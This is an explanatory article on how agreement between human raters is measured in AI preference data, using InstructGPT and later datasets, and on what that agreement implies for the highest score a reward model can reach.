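# Agreement between human raters and the limits it sets on measuring AI alignment

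## How preferences are collected and how agreement between raters is measured

Developers often evaluate AI systems by asking people to read a prompt and two outputs and pick the better output. They use thousands of these choices both to train a language model and to measure how well the training worked. They rely on human choices because the qualities they want are hard to write down as a formula. A language model at first learns only to predict the next piece of a text, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measures how much of its wording a machine's summary shares with a person's, track human judgments of quality poorly. The people who choose also disagree with one another, which affects everything developers compute from their choices.

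InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built before ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained it from GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020, in three steps. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which outputs people prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its outputs received higher scores from the second. They called a model aligned if it was helpful, truthful and harmless, and their main evidence for this was again the contractors' preferences. Newer models have since overtaken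 InstructGPT, but researchers still collect preferences in much the same way.

The unit of this evidence is the preference comparison, in which one rater chooses the better of two outputs for the same prompt. A rater (also called an annotator, labeler or grader) is a person who judges model outputs. OpenAI's raters each ranked four to nine outputs for a prompt, and the researchers converted each ranking into comparisons between every possible pair of outputs. A ranking of K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four outputs yield 6 and nine yield 36.

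Ranking several outputs at once saves a great deal of labor, but the resulting pairs carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons. A rater who ranks output A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, even without comparing them directly. Leaving ties aside, four outputs can be ranked in only 24 ways, while six separate comparisons could produce 64 combinations of results. Because the pairs overlap, when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the model learned the examples too closely after a single pass and did worse on new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together during training.

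Developers train a reward model on these preference comparisons to score outputs, then use its scores to train another model. InstructGPT's reward model gives each output a single score. The difference d between two outputs' scores is the predicted log odds that a rater will prefer the first to the second, so the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores mean a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 means about 73 percent. The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the output that a rater chose.

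A win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one system's output to another's. Ouyang and colleagues used it as their main measure, comparing their models with a fixed opponent, a version of GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' written answers. An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades outputs in place of a human rater. For example, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave such judges a question with two answers and asked them to choose the better one or declare a tie.

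### InstructGPT's raters and how often they agreed

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, and screened them with a test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. For the flagging and ranking, the researchers checked how often a candidate's labels matched their own, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. Those who passed went through onboarding, worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers kept the team small because they wanted close contact with people who did the work full time. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent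 Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and three quarters were under 35.

The researchers had thus picked their raters partly for agreeing with them, and had then coached those raters. To see whether their results would hold for other people, they hired another group, the held-out raters, from the same two vendors. They gave this group no screening test and used none of its work for training.

Training raters agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time, and held-out raters 77.3 ± 1.3 percent. Ouyang and colleagues compare these figures with the 73 ± 4 percent agreement between researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020).

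Raters whom OpenAI had not screened agreed with each other more often than those it had screened. The gap is 4.7 percentage points, with a combined margin of error of about ± 2.0, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. The screening test measured agreement with the researchers, not among contractors, and the two groups may not have judged equally difficult outputs. Whatever the cause, an agreement figure is not a measure of the raters' quality.

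The match between 72.6 and 73 is also less precise than it looks, because the InstructGPT paper reports 95 percent confidence intervals, while Stiennon and colleagues report one standard error. As a 95 percent confidence interval, 73 ± 4 would be roughly 73 ± 8, which includes both of the InstructGPT figures. Stiennon and colleagues also found that their contractors agreed with the researchers 77 ± 2 percent of the time, at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Anyone reporting an agreement figure therefore needs to state who was compared with whom.

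Measuring agreement requires at least two raters on the same item, which most preference data lacks. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge each of most InstructGPT comparisons. In its summarization project, about 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and only these could be used to compare raters. Even when several people have judged an item, the published data may not include their separate answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how different rater pools judge the same items, found few preference datasets that include them. One of these, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores and no rater identities, so nobody can recompute agreement from it.

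### Agreement rate, kappa and alpha

The agreement rate, A, is the share of comparisons on which two raters drawn from the pool make the same choice. When more than two raters judge a comparison, every pair of raters counts. Three raters who split 2 to 1 form three pairs, only one of which agrees, so their comparison contributes one third, while a unanimous comparison contributes 1. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. The experts were unanimous on 57.8 percent of the report pairs, which gives an agreement rate of 57.8 + 42.2/3, or about 71.9 percent, close to the 71.4 percent the paper reports.

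Two people who tossed coins would agree half the time, so the floor for an agreement rate of 72.6 percent is 50 and not 0. Chance-corrected measures take this into account. The best known for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, defines as

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where E is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

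The table below applies it to two imaginary raters whose agreement matches that of InstructGPT's training raters. They judge 1,000 comparisons, with the two outputs in random order.

| | Rater 2 picks the first output | Rater 2 picks the second output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks the first output | 363 | 137 | 500 |
| Rater 1 picks the second output | 137 | 363 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

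The raters agree on 363 + 363 = 726 comparisons, so A is 0.726. Because the order is random, a rater who favors neither position will pick the first output about half the time. The chance that both pick the first is 0.5 × 0.5, and the chance that both pick the second is the same, so E is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.726 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.45.

For two options in random order, kappa is 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. The held-out raters' 77.3 percent agreement therefore gives a kappa of about 0.55. The formula also fits the data of Lv and colleagues, where an agreement rate of 0.714 gives 0.428, the value they report for Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters. Raters would have a kappa of 0.45 if they always agreed on 45 percent of comparisons and tossed coins on the rest, although other patterns of disagreement give the same number.

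Correcting for chance agreement changes how researchers describe their results. Ouyang and colleagues called their raw agreement rates "quite high". Lv and colleagues had almost the same raw agreement but called their kappa "moderate", based on a 1977 scale that many papers use. James notes that the cutoffs on such scales are not universally accepted, and the kappa value is a better guide than the label.

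Kappa can also mislead when one label is far more common than the other. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when a model should use what it remembers about a user, two raters checked 200 pairs of test items. One rater accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5 percent of the pairs. Two raters accepting pairs at these rates would also be expected to agree 99.5 percent of the time by chance (1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005), so kappa is 0. This does not show that the raters worked badly, because the only possible exception in the set was the pair they disagreed on, and one pair is too few to tell whether they recognize exceptions in the same way.

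Random order protects preference comparisons from this problem only if the analyst records choices by position. Suppose two raters agree on 80 percent of comparisons between a new system and an old one, and each prefers the new system 80 percent of the time. If the labels are "first" and "second", E is 0.5 and kappa is 0.60. If the labels are "new" and "old", E rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and kappa falls to about 0.38. The raters' choices are the same in both calculations, but the second treats the agreement expected from both raters usually preferring the new system as chance agreement.

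Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D/D′, where D is the observed disagreement and D′ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits a pool of 40 people who each see a small part of the data. On graded scales, it can also count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. In the table above, D is 0.274 and D′ is almost exactly 0.5, so alpha is about 0.45, the same as kappa.

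For two raters with no missing labels, alpha and Cohen's kappa are only approximately equal, and only when the raters use each label at similar rates, though James calls the two measures equivalent. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies, while alpha pools the labels from both raters. If one rater picks the first output 60 percent of the time, the other picks it 40 percent of the time, and they agree on 70 percent of a large set of comparisons, kappa is 0.42 and alpha is 0.40. The difference rarely matters for preference comparisons in which the outputs are shown in random order.

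### How ties change the figure

When two outputs are about equally good, the agreement rate depends on how the analyst handles ties. OpenAI's ranking interface for InstructGPT encouraged raters to tie outputs of similar quality, and the researchers dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. When Ouyang and colleagues report agreement rates for InstructGPT, they do not say how they handled ties. In their summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison on which either person expressed indifference.

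The effect can be large. For example, two hypothetical raters might compare the same 100 pairs of outputs. They choose the same output in 53 pairs and different outputs in 20. Both call a tie in 7 pairs, and only one calls a tie in the remaining 20.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every comparison with a tie | 53/73 | 72.6% |
| Give half credit when only one rater calls a tie | (53 + 7 + 10)/100 | 70% |
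| Forbid ties, so that a rater who would have called one tosses a coin | (53 + 13.5)/100 | 66.5% |
| Count a tie as a third answer | (53 + 7)/100 | 60% |

Kappa also changes, but by less, because chance agreement is lower with three possible answers. It is about 0.45 with ties dropped and about 0.36 with ties counted as a third answer, assuming both raters call ties equally often and otherwise favor neither position. Dropping ties gives the highest figure because it removes the comparisons raters found hardest to decide. Agreement rates from studies that drop ties are therefore not comparable with rates from studies that force a choice.

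With an LLM judge, the number of ties can depend on the procedure too. Zheng and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Some of those ties occur because the judge favors the answer in a particular position, not because the answers are equally good.

### Agreement as an upper limit

Many researchers treat the agreement rate between raters as the most that a model can achieve, because it seems unreasonable to ask a model to match people's choices more often than people match each other's. Lv and colleagues, whose experts agreed on 71.4 percent of pairs, call that rate a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the experts' labels. Their own system reached 65.68 percent, and they conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous cases and few from a lack of ability.

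*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphic designs, defines a "natural upper bound" as how often one rater agrees with the majority of the other four, which averages 74.1 percent. The paper treats any model accuracy above 78 percent on this data as suspect, most likely a sign of leaked test answers or faulty labels.

Other researchers are more cautious. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) also derives upper bounds for models from human agreement, but notes that these are estimates a model may exceed. James cites work that advises against treating agreement as a strict upper limit.

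InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and its reward model predicted their choices roughly 70 percent of the time. If a model cannot agree with a rater more often than another rater does, the reward model had almost nothing left to learn from them. Whether that limit holds is disputed and needs to be tested.

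## From an agreement rate to the highest score a model can reach

A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 80 percent of a large pool of raters prefer the first of two outputs. Two raters drawn at random both choose the first output with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and both choose the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so they agree 68 percent of the time. A model that always chooses the first output agrees with a random rater 80 percent of the time. Its rate is higher because it never chooses the output the minority prefers, as a second rater sometimes would.

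The highest score a model can reach is therefore the agreement ceiling, C, not the agreement rate, A. C is the highest expected agreement any predictor can reach with a single rater drawn from the pool. Developers rarely have enough labels to measure C directly, but they can use A to calculate a range that contains it.

### Deriving the range

Let p be the share of the rater pool that prefers the first output in one comparison. Two random raters both choose the first output with probability p² and both choose the second with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A predictor that chooses the first output matches a random rater with probability p, and one that chooses the second matches with probability 1 − p. The best possible score is the larger of these, max(p, 1 − p), which a predictor gets by choosing the majority label. Choosing between the outputs at random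 gives a weighted average of the two scores, so it cannot do better.

| Split | Two raters agree | Majority label matches one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 60% |
| 75 to 25 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 90 to 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 100 to 0 | 100% | 100% |

The gap is widest, at 12.5 percentage points, when the pool splits 75 to 25. It disappears when raters are unanimous or evenly divided.

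To average over many comparisons, it helps to work with the majority's lead, m, which is the majority's share minus the minority's. An 80 to 20 split has a lead of 0.6. On a comparison with lead m, the majority label matches a random rater with probability (1 + m)/2, and two raters agree with probability (1 + m²)/2. Over a whole dataset, then:

C = (1 + average of m)/2

A = (1 + average of m²)/2

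Because m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, so A cannot exceed C. The square of an average also never exceeds the average of the squares, so (2C − 1)² cannot exceed 2A − 1. Together these give

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

For two outputs in random order, 2A − 1 is also kappa, so the ceiling runs from (1 + κ)/2 to (1 + √κ)/2.

### The ceiling for InstructGPT

InstructGPT's training raters agreed 72.6 percent of the time, so 2A − 1 is 0.452 and its square root is about 0.672. The ceiling lies between 72.6 percent and (1 + 0.672)/2, or 83.6 percent. Each end of the range corresponds to a different pattern of disagreement:

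- In the all-or-nothing pattern, raters are unanimous on 45 percent of comparisons and toss coins on the other 55 percent. No predictor can match coin tosses more than half the time, so C is 0.452 + 0.548/2, or 72.6 percent.
- In the uniform pattern, the pool splits 84 to 16 on every comparison. A predictor that always finds the majority label matches a random rater 83.6 percent of the time.

Real data probably lie in between, with some easy comparisons, some close calls and many that lean one way. InstructGPT's reward model scores roughly 70 percent, which could be anywhere from about 3 to about 14 points below its ceiling. Sampling error widens that range a little. The 95 percent confidence interval for A runs from 71.1 to 74.1 percent, which puts the upper limit on C between 82.5 and 84.7 percent.

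### The same inequality in two other fields

Statisticians have known the upper half of this inequality since the 1960s as a result about the nearest-neighbor rule, which classifies a new item by copying the label of the most similar item in its training data. With unlimited data, that item is practically identical to the new one, so copying its label is like asking a second rater about the same comparison. The rule's error rate then approaches the rate at which two raters disagree, 1 − A, which is the average of 2p(1 − p). The lowest error any classifier can achieve, called the Bayes error, is 1 − C.

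Cover and Hart (1967) showed in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* that if the Bayes error is R, the nearest-neighbor error is at most 2R(1 − R) with unlimited training data. Replacing R with 1 − C and the nearest-neighbor error with 1 − A gives 1 − A ≤ 2C(1 − C), which rearranges to the upper limit on C above. People often quote a simpler version, that the nearest-neighbor error is at most twice the Bayes error. For InstructGPT's raters, who disagreed 27.4 percent of the time, the simpler version implies that every predictor misses at least 13.7 percent of choices, and the full inequality raises this to 16.4 percent.

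Cover and Hart needed some conditions on how the data are distributed. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) removed them. Such conditions aren't needed with raters, because the second label is for the same comparison rather than a similar one.

In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, a test's reliability similarly limits its predictive validity. Reliability is the correlation between two repeated measurements, and predictive validity is the correlation between the test and some outcome. According to *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, validity can never exceed the square root of reliability.

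The square-root rule can be applied to preference comparisons by scoring each choice as +1 for the first output and −1 for the second. If the outputs are in random order, the choices of two raters who agree with probability A have a correlation of 2A − 1, which is 0.452 for InstructGPT. A predictor that matches a rater with probability c has a correlation of 2c − 1 with that rater. The rule limits this correlation to √0.452, or 0.672, so c can be at most 83.6 percent.

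The square root is larger than the reliability because two raters each add their own noise, while a good predictor adds none. A predictor that reports the exact split on every comparison always reaches a correlation of 0.672 with a single rater. A predictor that must choose one output reaches 0.672 only if every comparison has the same lead, as in the uniform pattern. Otherwise it loses information by treating a 51 to 49 split like a unanimous one.

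### Four labels can separate the two patterns

Collecting two labels per comparison gives the agreement rate, A, but no further information about the ceiling. A third label adds none either. A 2–1 split always contributes one third to A, so the share of unanimous comparisons must be (3A − 1)/2 whatever the pattern of disagreement. A fourth label does add information, as the table shows for an agreement rate of 72.6 percent.

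| Labels per comparison | Result | All-or-nothing pattern (C = 72.6%) | Uniform pattern (C = 83.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both agree | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | All agree | 59% | 59% |
| 4 | All agree | 52% | 49% |
| 4 | 3–1 | 27% | 40% |
| 4 | 2–2 | 21% | 11% |

If a share p of the pool prefers one option, four raters split 2–2 with probability 6p²(1 − p)². For a coin toss, that probability is 37.5 percent. Coin tosses make up 55 percent of comparisons in the all-or-nothing pattern, so 21 percent of comparisons in that pattern split 2–2. If the pool divides 84 to 16, the probability of a 2–2 split is only 11 percent.

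*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows more generally that t labels per item are enough to estimate the first t moments of the splits, meaning the averages of p, p² and so on up to p to the power t. The ceiling depends only on the size of the majority's lead, not on which output has it. When the outputs are in random order, the third moment adds no information about that size but the fourth does, which is why the fourth label matters.

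A fairly small sample can distinguish the two patterns. With four labels on each of 400 comparisons, an analyst should see about 82 results of 2–2 (give or take 16) under the all-or-nothing pattern and about 45 (give or take 13) under the uniform pattern. An intermediate count would narrow the range for the ceiling but not determine it exactly. For example, if 16 percent of results were 2–2, the ceiling would lie between about 76 and 81 percent.

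All four raters must come from the same pool. MultiPref's four labels come from two different pools, so the percentages in the table do not apply to it directly.

### Too few labels make the ceiling look too high

Averaging the majority's share across comparisons gives the highest score a model can reach, if the analyst knows the true splits. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022), by Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, uses the same idea to estimate the Bayes error, which for two options is the average minority share. With only a few labels per comparison, the estimate is biased because the observed majority includes people who landed on that side by chance.

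When each comparison has only one label, the majority share is always 100 percent, so the ceiling appears to be 100 percent. With two or three labels per comparison and InstructGPT's agreement rate, the average majority share is 86.3 percent, which is still higher than the ceiling can be. Ishida and colleagues prove that this upward bias shrinks toward zero as the number of labels per comparison grows. They can also remove it if they know from another source which option most raters in the pool prefer.

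The 74.1 percent upper bound in *TASTE*, the graphic-design dataset, has this problem. The paper describes it as a rater's agreement with the majority of the other four, but the formula divides the larger vote count by five, which gives the share of raters in the majority. If five raters tossed coins, the majority share would average 68.75 percent, even though the ceiling for predicting a coin toss is 50 percent. If the raters chose independently, an average of 74.1 percent implies a ceiling of about 59 to 69 percent against a single new rater. A model's score against the majority of all five is a different quantity and can be higher.

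More sophisticated estimates do not fully solve the problem either. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the same limit, the best possible match with a single random rater, on GoEmotions. This dataset contains texts labeled by emotion, with about 3.4 labels each. With emotions grouped into seven categories, estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 25.8 to 39.1 percent across statistical methods. The tested classifier had an error of 38.8 percent, so it looked either far from the limit or already at it, depending on the method.

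To avoid using the same labels twice, Inoshita also estimated the limit from some raters and scored the classifier against others. By these estimates, unavoidable error made up from 38 to 103 percent of the classifier's error. True unavoidable error can't exceed the classifier's total error, and Inoshita reads a figure above 100 percent as a sign of a bad estimate, not of superhuman performance. The only conclusion that held under every method was that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

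### Models that exceed rater agreement

Researchers had reported such models long before anyone tested the supposed limit. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) tried to find where the idea of this limit came from. They and a professional literature search service found papers by prominent researchers that asserted it, but none that cited a source.

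The search service then looked for counterexamples. It gathered around 100 papers and excluded those in which rater agreement was higher than the system's score, or which did not discuss the relationship between the two. The 6 remaining papers covered 20 systems that scored above rater agreement. Their tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, identifying heart attacks from health records and detecting lies in material from real trials. Across the 20 systems, the median agreement between raters was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

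Boguslav and Cohen selected these systems for beating rater agreement, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Most of the comparisons also use different measures for people and machines. Systems were usually scored with F1, which combines precision (how many of the items a system flags are correct) with recall (how many of the correct items it flags). Some papers measured agreement between raters with kappa, which, unlike F1, corrects for chance agreement. The two are nearly equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as when people mark phrases in a long text, but not in a yes-or-no task. Two raters who agree on 72.6 percent of evenly balanced yes-or-no questions have an F1 of about 0.73 and a kappa of 0.45. A system with an F1 of 0.60 would seem to beat them if its F1 were compared with their kappa.

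Boguslav and Cohen argue that their examples are more than noise because systems scored higher on tasks where raters agreed more. The correlation is strong (0.81), but it would also appear if some tasks were easier for both raters and systems. The examples are best read as a reason to doubt the limit, and controlled simulations provide better evidence.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, ran such simulations, scoring people and models with the same measure. In their first experiment, each item was a number x drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two simulated raters labeled it positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so their labels were nearly certain for extreme items and close to a coin toss when x was near 0. Each rater labeled half of the 1,000 training items. The researchers fitted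 a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to these labels and compared its predictions with both raters' labels on 100 new items. They repeated the process 100 times.

The model's average F1 against the raters was 0.67 and its kappa was about 0.35, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for the raters against each other. The equations predict nearly the same numbers. For raters who behave this way, they give an agreement rate (A) of about 58.7 percent and a ceiling (C) of about 67.5 percent, which correspond to kappas of 0.17 and 0.35. The model scored very close to the ceiling even though it had learned from noisy labels.

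In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the setup more realistic. They gave the two raters different thresholds for calling an item positive, made the raters more consistent, and in some runs added randomness to the model's predictions. They also introduced a second variable that the raters used but the model had no access to. This made the model misspecified, as any real model is to some degree.

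The model agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations of settings. It also did so in a case the researchers considered realistic, with slightly different thresholds, a mildly misspecified model and a kappa of 0.61 between raters. Differences between the raters' thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise closer to each rater than the raters were to each other.

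In all eight cases where the model scored below rater agreement, the raters were using the hidden variable. In seven of them, the model's predictions were also partly random. In the eighth, the raters were highly consistent, had identical thresholds and relied on the hidden variable half as much as on the visible one. A second rater could then predict the first using information the model lacked. A model that scores below rater agreement may therefore be missing something, and it must capture most of what raters respond to in order to exceed that agreement.

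Foley (2018), by contrast, argues in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* that a classifier outperforming a reasonable simulation of a person may just be learning noise in the dataset. He tested this on 343 web pages that people had rated for controversy. He simulated a person by picking one of each page's existing labels at random, and took the average label as the truth. He measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random controversial page above a random noncontroversial one. The simulated person had a median AUC of 0.890, and the best published classifier had 0.856. Foley concluded that researchers should distrust any further gains on this dataset.

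His advice makes sense for such a small dataset, where the simulated person's AUC was 0.862 at the 5th percentile and 0.917 at the 95th. Repeated testing on the same pages can also favor a classifier that fits their particular labels. But his simulated person is one randomly chosen rater, including that rater's noise. A classifier that had learned what most people think could beat this simulation even on new pages with new raters, whose noise it could not have memorized.

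### What the ceiling assumes

The inequality requires raters to judge independently. If two raters copied the same coin tosses, they would agree every time (A = 100 percent), but a predictor that could not see the tosses would match them only half the time (C = 50 percent). Raters who discuss specific comparisons can similarly raise their agreement without making their choices easier to predict. Shared instructions are different, because a model can learn the preferences they produce.

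The inequality also assumes that the raters for both A and C come from the same large pool. For example, two fixed raters who never change their minds might agree on 72.6 percent of comparisons. A predictor that knew their answers could match both on those comparisons and one of them on the rest, for an average of 86.3 percent, which is above the 83.6 percent limit. This can happen because the agreement rate is always measured between two different people, while the derivation allows the same person to be drawn twice. With 40 raters, as at OpenAI, the effect would be small, moving the range from 72.6–83.6 percent to at most about 73.3–84.1 percent. Switching to a different pool can matter more, since the new raters may split differently on the same outputs.

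Finally, the predictor must not know which rater's choice it is predicting. Suppose 60 percent of raters always prefer the shorter answer and 40 percent always prefer the longer one. Two random raters agree 52 percent of the time, and a predictor that does not know the rater can reach 60 percent. A predictor that knows each rater's taste can reach 100 percent, because each rater is perfectly consistent.

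A personalized predictor is limited by test-retest consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same answer to the same comparison twice. The same algebra applies, with each rater's consistency in place of the agreement rate between raters. If raters repeated their choices 90 percent of the time without remembering their earlier answers, the highest score a personalized predictor could reach would be between 90 and 94.7 percent. Richie and colleagues point out that their first experiment also describes one rater labeling the test items twice, since their two raters follow the same rule. A model can therefore score higher than test-retest consistency too.

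Brain-imaging researchers already use this kind of limit. In *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*, they built a model for each person and set its limit at the square root of the correlation between that person's scans in different sessions. The limit averaged 0.80 and the models' correlation averaged 0.71. But a model exceeded its estimated limit in 17.4 percent of cases, and the researchers suspect some of the reliability estimates were too low. Test-retest consistency estimates based on a few repeated questions per rater would have similar problems.

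### Accuracy against a true label nobody has seen

The agreement ceiling limits how often a model can match people's choices. Some comparisons also have a correct answer, even if nobody has checked it, such as which of two summaries contains a factual error. On these, a model might be more accurate than its raters. Xu, Walder and Xu worked out when agreement figures alone can establish that it is, in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021).

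Xu and colleagues first derive an upper limit on the average rater's accuracy. Two raters who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one rater is right, another is at least as likely as usual to be right, since some items are easier than others. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their individual accuracies. In a large pool, the average rater's accuracy is therefore at most √A, where A is the agreement rate.

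InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6 percent gives a maximum of √0.726, or 85.2 percent. With only two options, raters who are both wrong also agree. Including those cases lowers the maximum to (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, where A is the agreement rate. This gives 83.6 percent, which is also the upper limit on the ceiling.

The other half of the argument gives a lower limit for the model's true accuracy. Xu and colleagues compare the model with reference labels, usually the majority label from several raters. They assume that when the reference label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to choose the correct label as any particular wrong one. Under this assumption, the model gains no more agreement by matching wrong reference labels than it loses by being right when the reference is wrong, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the reference.

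Together, the two limits imply that a model is more accurate than the average rater if it agrees with the majority label more often than √A. The researchers also calculate how confident one can be in this conclusion given the number of test items.

Both assumptions held in tests on two tasks with known correct answers, naming the most common color and naming the most common shape in computer-generated images. Each task had 100 images and ten crowdworkers. On the shape task, for instance, raters were right 54.2 percent of the time overall and 58.6 percent of the time when another rater was right.

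Xu and colleagues then applied the test to SNLI, a benchmark in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They estimated that the average rater's accuracy was at most 87.9 percent. SemBERT, a language model of the time, agreed with the reference labels on 91.9 percent of 10,000 test items, which gave a confidence of 0.9999 that it was more accurate than the average rater. On a sentiment task with two labels and 1,821 test items, the best model also passed the threshold, but with a confidence of only 0.62. On a version with five labels, no model passed the threshold.

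This test cannot certify any model when the data contain only one rater's choice per comparison, as most preference data do. A model's agreement with a single rater is at most (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, which is never higher than the threshold of √A. For InstructGPT, even a perfect predictor of raters' choices would score at most 83.6 percent, below the threshold of 85.2 percent. The sharper threshold for two options is also 83.6 percent, so a model could equal it but not exceed it. Certification needs reference labels that combine several raters' choices.

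For preference data, the assumption about the model's errors is the hardest to defend. With two options, it requires the model to be right at least half the time when the majority label is wrong. That was plausible in the image experiment, where the models detected and counted shapes and did not learn to imitate the crowdworkers. A reward model learns from raters' choices, so it can also learn their shared mistakes. If most raters prefer a confident but false answer to a hesitant true one, a model trained on their choices will tend to score it higher too, and its agreement with them will overstate its accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of items with known correct answers. That is possible for factual errors, but not for comparisons that are purely a matter of taste, which have no true label.

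## Why raters disagree and why agreement rates differ between studies

The agreement ceiling for a comparison depends only on how many raters choose each output. If a quarter of raters disagree with the rest, the ceiling is 75 percent, whether they misread an output or prefer shorter answers. More careful reading would remove the misreadings but not the preference, so anyone who wants to raise a ceiling, or decide whether to respect it, needs to know why raters disagree.

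### Four sources of disagreement

Rater error is disagreement that would vanish if each rater were careful and consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) One rater gave the same reply, which only repeated the user's prompt, 47 points on one occasion and 1 on another. The researchers suspect the 47 came from careless reading. Attention checks and more time per item can reduce such errors.

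Unclear prompts cause disagreement even among careful raters. In HelpSteer2, one user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One output introduced itself as a server and described its strengths, while the other displayed a database command line and waited for input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, count both as valid readings of the request. A more specific prompt, or a note telling raters what the user wanted, would resolve the disagreement. Instructions to raters can also be unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

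Raters find it hard to agree when outputs are nearly equal in quality. In a pilot study for UPHELD, a dataset of rated dialogues, raters struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently, so the researchers asked instead whether each reply was reasonable (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*). Allowing ties also helps, as does comparing outputs that differ more. LLM judges have similar trouble with close comparisons. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), they agreed least when comparing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B, two sizes of the same model.

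Some disagreement remains even when every rater is careful and consistent. In MultiPref, one model used 356 words to answer whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and another used 53. Some people want the detail and others want the short answer. People also differ in their values, so one grieving user may want religious comfort while another may find it intrusive. Developers can raise agreement by choosing more similar raters or by telling raters which standard to apply, but neither changes what users want. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different answers cannot all be right.

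Several of these sources of disagreement can affect the same comparison. For instance, a rater's slight preference for shorter outputs may affect their choice only when the two outputs are otherwise equally good.

### How often each cause appears

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied why raters disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 originally contained only combined scores, but its creators helped the researchers publish the individual ones. In MultiPref, four raters judged each comparison and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each output from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between a rater's scores for two outputs as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

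A comparison counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which output was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of MultiPref comparisons and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 comparisons diverged. In 11 percent of all MultiPref comparisons and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, each output had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Near-equal quality is unlikely to explain these stronger disagreements.
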